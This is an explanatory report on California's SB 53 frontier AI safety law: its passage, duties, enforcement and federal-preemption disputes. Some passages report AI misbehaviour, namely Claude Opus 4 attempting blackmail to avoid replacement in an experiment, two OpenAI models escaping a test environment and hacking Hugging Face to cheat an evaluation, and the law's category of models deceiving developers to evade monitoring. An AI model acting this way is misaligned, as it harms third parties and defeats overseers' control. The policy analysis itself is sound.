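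He also addressed the duplication objection. If the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, he wrote, California would have to align its rules so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He pointed to the bill's federal-equivalence provision for incident reports as a start, and asked the Legislature to continue monitoring federal developments. These statements, along with his stated wish to press the federal government to act, suggest that he was not giving up on federal oversight.

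The Office of the Governor of California was blunter in the accompanying release. It said SB 53 mattered all the more because the federal government had failed to pass "comprehensive, sensible AI policy", a gap it said the law would fill. This complaint was about something the federal government had never done. The release did not mention Trump, although Newsom's office had named him in the headline of its June announcement of the working group's report.

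### Why did Newsom sign this bill and not the last one?

The Legislature passed both bills, as The Hill noted, so the outcomes differed mainly because Governor Newsom made different decisions a year apart. During that year, the bill, the expert advice, the evidence about AI and the federal government all changed, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these changes. Newsom also negotiated with Wiener in private, and a signing message is written to justify a decision, so it may omit some of the reasons. The record can still show which explanations have direct support.

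The best-supported explanation is that the bill was much milder. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee on 11 September that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". The governor's staff therefore helped shape the version he signed, which required no audits and had a lower maximum penalty than the previous version.

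Given SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, its maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit for a violation. SB 1047 could also have kept a dangerous model off the market, while SB 53 lets developers release any model if they follow their own published rules. KQED gave this explanation in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

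It does not fit everything Newsom had said. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same weakness, because it sets its threshold at the same number of computing operations, and its revenue test limits the heaviest duties to even fewer companies. The trade groups told the Legislature this twice, and Newsom signed the bill anyway. Either he cared less about model size than his veto message suggested, or he found a flawed threshold acceptable in a law that mostly required disclosure.

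Newsom had asked for a policy based on evidence and science, and then commissioned a working group of experts to supply one. He called their report "a roadmap" in his signing message. Vetoing SB 53 would have been awkward for him because the bill's author presented it as the advice of Newsom's own experts. The report also changed the industry's argument. In September, the trade groups claimed that SB 53 departed from the report, but they did not dispute that the report was the right starting point.

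The group's report made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill, but it did not settle the law's contents and does not explain why they were so mild. The group favoured outside evaluation of models and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but the final bill dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The Assembly committee wrote in July that SB 53 incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the group, and in September that it incorporated "some".

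**Anthropic's support.** According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Its endorsement made it harder to claim that the law would drive developers out of California. But Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters in July. Its letter described the bill as amended in September and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The concessions probably helped win the company's support, so this explanation partly overlaps with the first. When Dixon asked why the other large companies had taken no position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Meta called the law "a positive step", but only after Newsom signed it.

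New evidence of risk helps to explain why the subject stayed on the agenda, but not the choice between the bills, because greater danger is, if anything, a reason to prefer the stricter one. Some of the alarming studies in the committee's analyses predated the veto, including one from 2022 in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to design thousands of possible chemical weapons. The newer evidence included OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. It also included an experiment published by Anthropic, in which researchers let Claude Opus 4 learn that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail him.

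Of the five explanations, the revocation has the weakest support. Wiener alluded to it in April, when the bill had little to do with it, and did not do so again in his later statements to the Assembly. Committee staff did not use it to justify the reporting duties. Newsom wrote about the lack of a federal framework, but he had also noted this when he vetoed SB 1047. The revocation may have weakened the opposition, and it may have made Newsom less willing to wait for federal experts, but he did not say so.

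The U.S. Senate's decision to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws probably had more effect than the revocation. If the Senate had kept the ban, California might have been unable to enforce the duties that Wiener added a week later.

Newsom would probably have signed SB 53 even if Biden's order had survived. He would still have had his experts' report, the support of a leading developer and a mild bill that his staff had helped to write. The trade groups could have added a sixth complaint, that developers were already sending confidential safety reports to the Commerce Department. But Wiener had accepted many of their other requests, and he might have addressed this complaint by letting companies reuse parts of their federal reports.

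Newsom has since signed a separate law on outside assessments of AI, the part of the working group's advice that SB 53 had mostly left out. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the new law, used the federal-gap argument more directly than Wiener had. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

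## Does SB 53 supply what the federal government stopped doing?

SB 53 replaces some of the requirements that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, and it adds several that the order never contained. The largest developers must now tell the public how they assess catastrophic risks; they once reported on this only to the Commerce Department. But the law doesn't require companies to notify California before they train a frontier model or to report computing clusters capable of training one.

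### Who owes what

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one with that intention. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table lists the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
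|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report when releasing a model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
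| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law centres on a safety framework, in which a large developer has to explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the danger that a model used internally might get around human oversight. The law does not set a standard for any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes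 the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

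Critical safety incidents, which developers have to report, are narrower than the name suggests. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

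Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if nobody has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California.

Ordinary incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. State law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, so SB 53 requires public disclosure only of the frameworks and transparency reports.

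Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Only large developers are liable, so a smaller developer that hides an incident faces no civil penalty under the act, even though small companies can also lose control of a model.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. One amendment removed contractors from coverage, according to a California Legislature analysis.

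The new whistleblower protections are narrow, but "illusion" is too strong a word for them. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework. The older law therefore now protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports such a violation. This closes much of the gap the working group found in whistleblower law.

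### The federal and state duties compared

| Function | Biden's order, until January 2025 | SB 53, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Confidential report, from the planning stage | None |
| Model weights | Confidential report on who held them and how the company guarded them | Published security practices; nothing on who holds them |
| Test results | Confidential red-team results | Public summaries of risk assessments at release |
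| Models used only inside the company | Part of the ongoing reports | Confidential summaries, usually quarterly |
| Large computing clusters | Report on existence, location and power | None |
| Specialized biological models | Covered above 10^23 operations | Generally outside the law |
| Government testing | Voluntary, by the AI Safety Institute | None by the state; developers assess themselves |
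| Safety incidents | No separate duty | Report within 15 days or 24 hours |

The biggest loss is early warning of planned training. Under SB 53, a large developer needs a framework once it starts training, but it need not publish anything about a particular model until it releases that model to outsiders. An official who wanted to prepare for a dangerous new ability would usually learn of it on the same day as the public.

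Of SB 53's requirements, the summaries of risks from internal use most resemble the lost federal reports. Developers submit them regularly and confidentially, and they can cover models that the public does not know exist. But a developer may choose another "reasonable" schedule instead of the usual three months, and it has to summarize only the assessments it has made, a weakness the federal order shared. SB 53 does at least require the developer to publish its approach to assessing these risks and to follow it.

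Some of the confidential information California collects might not reach the federal government. SB 53 allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with it, but that permission does not cover internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 therefore offers no clear substitute to defence officials who relied on section 4.2 of Biden's order to learn about unreleased models.

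California also did not copy the Commerce Department's power to inspect companies and take sworn testimony. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a company or test a model. The Attorney General can investigate under other laws, but those investigations are slower and usually happen after something has gone wrong. Voluntary federal testing continued after the revocation, so California had less testing to replace.

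SB 53 also has no counterpart to the lower federal threshold for biological models. It covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences would generally fall outside that definition, however much computation its training used. The omission is odd, given Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked specialized models.

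California clearly went further than the federal government on public disclosure. Journalists and rival researchers can compare a company's published promises with its conduct, which no outsider could do with confidential survey answers. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. Summaries can still lack detail. For example, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a model, but it can lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

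### Keeping a threshold from a revoked order

California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations after Trump revoked the order that introduced it into American policy. The revocation did not make that number less suitable. SB 53 also counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot avoid the law by stopping the first stage of training just below the threshold.

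The revocation removed the federal definition that California might have followed. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions, aligning them with a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes. Biden's order contained such a definition, and as of September 2025 the federal government had not replaced it.

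The department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature has to pass them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized this arrangement for making the law too hard to update and argued that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards. The technical conditions in Biden's order were easier to keep current because the Secretary of Commerce could update them without a vote.

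### One model at three dates

Take a developer with $600 million in revenue in the previous year. It trains a language model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4×10^13), the short pieces of text that a model processes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, about two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is:

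6 × (5×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 operations

This is 20 percent over the threshold. With 33 trillion tokens, the same model would have been just under it. Suppose the company starts training at the beginning of the month and releases the model four months later.

In September 2024, Biden's order required the company to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security, who held its model weights and the results of its red-team tests. It did not have to tell California or the public anything. The deadline for reporting was less clear. The department had sent out its only survey in January and had just proposed quarterly reports. A company that received the survey had to answer it, but one that began frontier training later in the year had no fixed deadline.

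Whether the company also has to report its cluster depends on how fast it wants to train. If its machines run at 40 percent of their theoretical capacity, it can finish in 100 days on a cluster capable of about 3.5×10^19 operations per second, roughly a third of the order's reporting threshold. To train faster, it would need a larger cluster and might have to report it.

In June 2025 the company does not have to report on the model to the federal government or California. It can choose whether to let CAISI test the model. It releases the model in October, after Newsom has signed SB 53 but before the law takes effect, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. From 1 January 2026 it must have a safety framework, because it has trained a frontier model and its revenue is above the law's threshold.

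In February 2026 SB 53 applies from the start:

1. When training begins, the company needs a published framework, and its covered employees need notice of their rights and an anonymous way to raise concerns.
2. During training, it sends the state nothing about the run itself, its location or the cluster.
3. If staff use the model internally, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks, normally every three months.
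4. On or before the release in June, it publishes a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments and their results.
5. If it discovers a critical safety incident at any point, it has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger.

If the same company had revenue of $400 million, it would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries, and its transparency report could omit risk entirely. Its revenue would not have affected its obligations under Biden's order.

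### When a federal rule can stand in for California's

SB 53's federal-equivalence provision lets developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. It works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It has no duty to do so.
2. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
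3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
4. From then on, the developer satisfies California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53.
5. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office cancels the designation. The office must cancel it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

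The provision covers only incident reporting. A developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and submit its internal-use summaries. Because the federal document does not have to require reports to the state, California's Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to share the information.

Since a guidance document can qualify, California could make voluntary federal advice enforceable. A developer could ignore the advice until it made its declaration to the state. After that, failing to follow the advice would violate California law, and a large developer could face a penalty.

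The reporting duties in Biden's order would almost certainly not have qualified, because they set no deadline for reporting an incident. Even under the proposed quarterly rule, a company might have reported an incident three months after it happened, too late to be equivalent to a report due in 15 days. The provision could therefore help avoid future duplication, but it could not have removed the overlap with the old federal reports if they had survived.

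There is no sign that California has designated a federal rule. Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs developers to the state's own portal and mentions no federal alternative. A designation would be a formal regulation and might not appear there, but California has also had little to designate. The White House had still not published its framework for voluntary testing in September 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from Trump. That framework could qualify only if it contained incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as California's.

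### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The incident was close to the loss of control that legislators had worried about, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

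The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the state's answer. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can count only if the model deceived its own developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition was wider until September 2025, when an amendment limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature's analysis.

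SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in, since its reportable incidents included critical failures of safety controls and models acting without a user's request. Wiener now says Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. Biden's order supports Wiener's side less, because it had no incident deadline either. Under it, officials might have learned of the escape through later questions about security and testing, but they would have heard about it first from OpenAI's own announcement.

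*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in but did so anyway. A company with more to lose might have kept quiet, which SB 53 would have allowed. The internal-use summaries could have alerted the state, but the law does not define "internal use", and a company could argue that testing a model does not count.

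In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

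The company's motives may be mixed. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that large companies could afford such safeguards more easily than their competitors. A revenue threshold like the one already in SB 53 would protect the smallest rivals. Without further duties of this kind, though, the state would still receive less information about models in development than the Commerce Department was to receive under the order.

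### Compliance and enforcement

The published frameworks already let outsiders check whether companies do what they said they would. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the basis for the accusation. In May OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

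OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations of the models under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the company's models had just demonstrated.

If this account is right, OpenAI would have difficulty showing that it complied with SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its framework and publish summaries of the assessments it makes under it. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should have summarized the results when it released the models, and if it did not assign them, it did not follow its framework. Even so, a court that found three violations could impose at most $3 million in penalties, which would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

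Attorney General Rob Bonta's actions have not been limited to SB 53. At the end of September, he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation that included the Hugging Face incident. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. The subpoena let the state demand the kind of detail about security that Biden's order had routinely required.

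In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit overlaps in subject with SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But public nuisance is a much older legal doctrine, so the lawsuit is at best partial evidence of how well SB 53's penalties work.

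### Can the agencies check what companies tell them?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. SB 53 provides more clearly for the companies' role than for verification. A state employee can read a company's safety framework and notice what is missing, but cannot use SB 53 to make the company repeat a test in front of a government expert.

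In November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed the law, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort information about incidents by urgency. They also wanted the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The July break-in makes the request for incident information look especially well founded.

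The Carnegie authors know the subject well but are not detached from it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report. Cuéllar, a co-author, was one of the group's three leaders and now works at Anthropic. Another co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. That suggests the office is recruiting people who know the subject, but one appointment is weak evidence of its capacity.

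Some people who are usually wary of regulation support the law's basic design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That judgement about method is sound for 2025, when legislators knew little about what companies were doing. It is less reassuring about incidents like the July break-in, where the law's definitions excluded the evidence legislators most needed.

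Newsom has moved beyond transparency. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include state safety standards, wider incident reporting and power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. They also include independent testing during training, which could give the state an early view of new models that SB 53 does not provide. One of the four outside experts, Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

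These are recommendations, and most would need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The first official figures on SB 53 are due at about the same time. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on whistleblowers' reports. Both must aggregate and anonymize the information. Because there are few frontier developers, even aggregated reports may have to omit a lot to avoid identifying them. A low number of incidents would also be hard to interpret, because the count would exclude the July break-in.

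## Does a gap in federal oversight justify a state law?

Congress has no law on the height of garden fences, and nobody calls that a gap, because nobody thinks fences need federal attention. Supporters of SB 53 who spoke of a federal gap were therefore claiming more than that a law was missing. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI models pose a serious risk to people in California.
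2. The federal government does not adequately address that risk.
3. California can reduce the risk by passing a law.
4. California may pass one, because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress forbids it and the law does not treat people in other states unfairly.

The claim of serious risk is easier to defend now than it was in 2025. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to go public that month, it listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its AI's possible dangers. Companies that sell shares tend to list every danger they can think of, so the warning is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence because it was expensive. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September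 and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Earlier that month Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", and anyone who agrees with him can reject the argument's first premise, that the risk is serious.

The federal government has exercised some compulsory oversight of AI companies. According to Lau and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards. But this oversight covers two companies, began after the incidents, and came a year too late to affect the vote on SB 53.

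California can sue only over incidents it hears about, so its existing power to sue for public nuisance did not make a new statute unnecessary. An opponent could cite the lawsuit against OpenAI in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) as proof that this power was enough, but the public knew about the July break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

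Most of the objections concern whether California has the right to act. Wiener was already defending that right in 2024, when Semafor asked him whether California would become the de facto federal regulator. He replied that he would call it "California protecting California residents", though he hoped other states and eventually Congress would follow.

A state does not strictly need a gap in federal oversight to legislate. States have a general power to protect their residents and can often add rules to federal ones, as many do with the minimum wage. The gap matters more to whether a state law is worth the burden it imposes than to whether California can pass one.

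### Did Washington choose not to regulate?

A lack of federal rules can be a deliberate policy. A government may decide that an industry will do more good without rules, and state rules would then defeat that decision. In 1978, Congress began to phase out federal control of air fares and barred the states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. It would be hard to describe the resulting lack of fare rules as a gap for California to fill.

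Wiener dismissed this kind of reasoning at a conference in Washington in February 2026, calling it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act (Route Fifty, *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*, 2026). The airline law shows that the position is at least coherent. It may still be a bad idea for AI, where the possible harm is much worse than high fares. The better reply is that Congress has never adopted this position for AI.

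Congress came close to blocking the enforcement of state AI laws in 2025. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcement into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, partly because Senate rules bar provisions without a real budgetary effect from such bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with him, abandoned the deal, and offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate passed her amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

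Fewer senators wanted states to regulate AI than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear that he would lose. Some senators objected to the broadband condition, and others to the loss of state laws protecting children and musicians. Still, if Congress had decided that nobody should regulate AI, it could have used this vote to write that decision into law, and it declined. Republican leaders tried again to pass a ban later in the year, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

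Congress has not chosen regulation either. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Courts are generally reluctant to infer a policy from failed bills, because members vote against a bill for different reasons. Congress's record since 2025 looks much more like a deadlock than the airline law.

Trump made a clearer choice when he revoked the reporting duty in January 2025 and did not replace it. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that commits participating companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These substantial promises make it harder to describe federal policy as mere neglect. But they are voluntary, and a president's preference for voluntary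 measures does not bind the states.

The objection is therefore fairly accurate about the President's policy but not about Congress's, and only Congress could have made a federal decision not to regulate AI binding on California.

### Why the December 2025 order did not cancel SB 53

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, five months after the Senate had dropped a proposed moratorium on them. Under the Constitution, state law must yield to the Constitution itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties. The order is an instruction from the president to his own officials, so it cannot override state law by itself. A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject, and Congress has given no agency clear power over frontier AI safety.

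Trump therefore had to work indirectly. He tied states' broadband funding to their AI laws, which Wiener called "shameful", and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Attorney General set up a team for this in the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), dated 9 January. It quotes the order's claim that state laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This objection to SB 53 is weak because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

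To win a case, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute; citing the order is not enough. Colorado's law was an obvious target because it was the only state AI law that Trump had named in the order, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer described the department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

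The Colorado case would be a poor model for a legal challenge to SB 53. Colorado's law requires companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in areas like mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring, but exempts systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department argued that this violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. SB 53 does not sort people by race or sex, so the department would need a different argument. It could claim that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment or that the law burdens interstate commerce.

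By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the task force had sued over SB 53. It may still do so, and there are other ways to discourage a legislature. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) treated the order as a threat to SB 53 when the law was a month old. But Illinois enacted a frontier AI law seven months after the order, so the threat has not stopped every other state from following California.

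### Expertise that a state lacks

OpenAI argued in 2024 that national security risks should be handled by the federal agencies that understand them. How strong this objection is depends on what a state asks its officials to do. California officials can tell without classified knowledge that a company has published no safety framework, or has released a model without the risk assessment it promised, but they would need such knowledge to judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. SB 53 mostly leaves that judgement to the developer, which is a weakness but also makes the law suitable for a state.

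Federal experts can also help without regulating. On 16 October 2026, NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. According to Lau and colleagues, the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. California officials can now check a developer's framework against that advice.

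The objection is much stronger when officials have to act quickly. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in 2025 that SB 53 does not provide for emergency response. If the government learned of an imminent catastrophe, ARI argued, federal experts would need a plan and the legal authority to carry it out. California's Office of Emergency Services might receive a company's warning within 24 hours but have nobody who could tell whether it was serious.

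Members of Congress from both parties have proposed to fill that gap at the federal level. A bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in. California's advisers recommended a state shutdown power in November. The expertise objection applies far more to that proposal than to SB 53, because a mistaken shutdown could be very expensive and the people best placed to prevent one mostly work for the federal government.

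Federal expertise is a good reason to give the federal government a role in testing and emergencies, but not to let companies keep their safety practices secret in the meantime.

### One state's law in a national market

AI developers release the same model in every state. If California changes how a company tests its models, the change affects people across the country, who also share the costs, but only Californians can vote for the state's legislators. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* made this complaint in August 2025, when California had almost 50 AI bills pending, and warned that the state would gain "outsized influence" over the industry.

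OpenAI made a more practical proposal in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, asking California to harmonize its rules with national and international ones instead of adding to a patchwork. It suggested that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal body like CAISI.

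The European half of this proposal is reasonable, since the code contains detailed commitments on safety and security. The federal half would have undermined the state law, because a company could have complied by signing a voluntary agreement with an agency that had no duty to publish anything, and the public would have learned nothing from it. The Legislature accepted a small part of the idea in SB 53's federal-equivalence provision, which covers only incident reports and requires the federal rule to meet a minimum standard.

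In September 2025, Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies, turned the complaint about other states into a constitutional argument. The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long held that it also limits state laws where Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and courts can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. On this view, states should punish harmful uses of AI inside their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

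SB 53 is hard to fault for favouring California companies. It applies the same rules to developers in Texas and San Francisco, and California's own industry bears much of the cost because most of the leading companies are based there.

How a court would weigh the law's burdens against its benefits is harder to predict, but the most relevant recent precedent helps California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and the producers said they would have to rebuild their barns. The Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits, so the case does not settle every future dispute,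 but publishing a safety framework is a much smaller burden than rebuilding a barn.

The constitutional argument would be stronger against a state that tried to control development. In September 2026, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If Florida succeeded, one state would in effect decide what OpenAI could build for everyone. Andreessen Horowitz's distinction between use and development fits that case well. SB 53 falls somewhere in between, because it concerns how companies develop models but mostly requires them to describe their practices.

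### New York and Illinois

Complying with one disclosure law is cheap, but complying with fifty conflicting ones might be expensive. In 2025, opponents of SB 53 could only predict what other states would do. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which offer some evidence, although neither law takes effect until the start of 2027.

California and New York initially took different approaches. The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California had given up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, was still awaiting its governor's decision.

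The law New York eventually adopted looks a lot like California's. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 has the same revenue threshold and the same maximum penalty for a first violation, but New York allows up to $3 million for later ones. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

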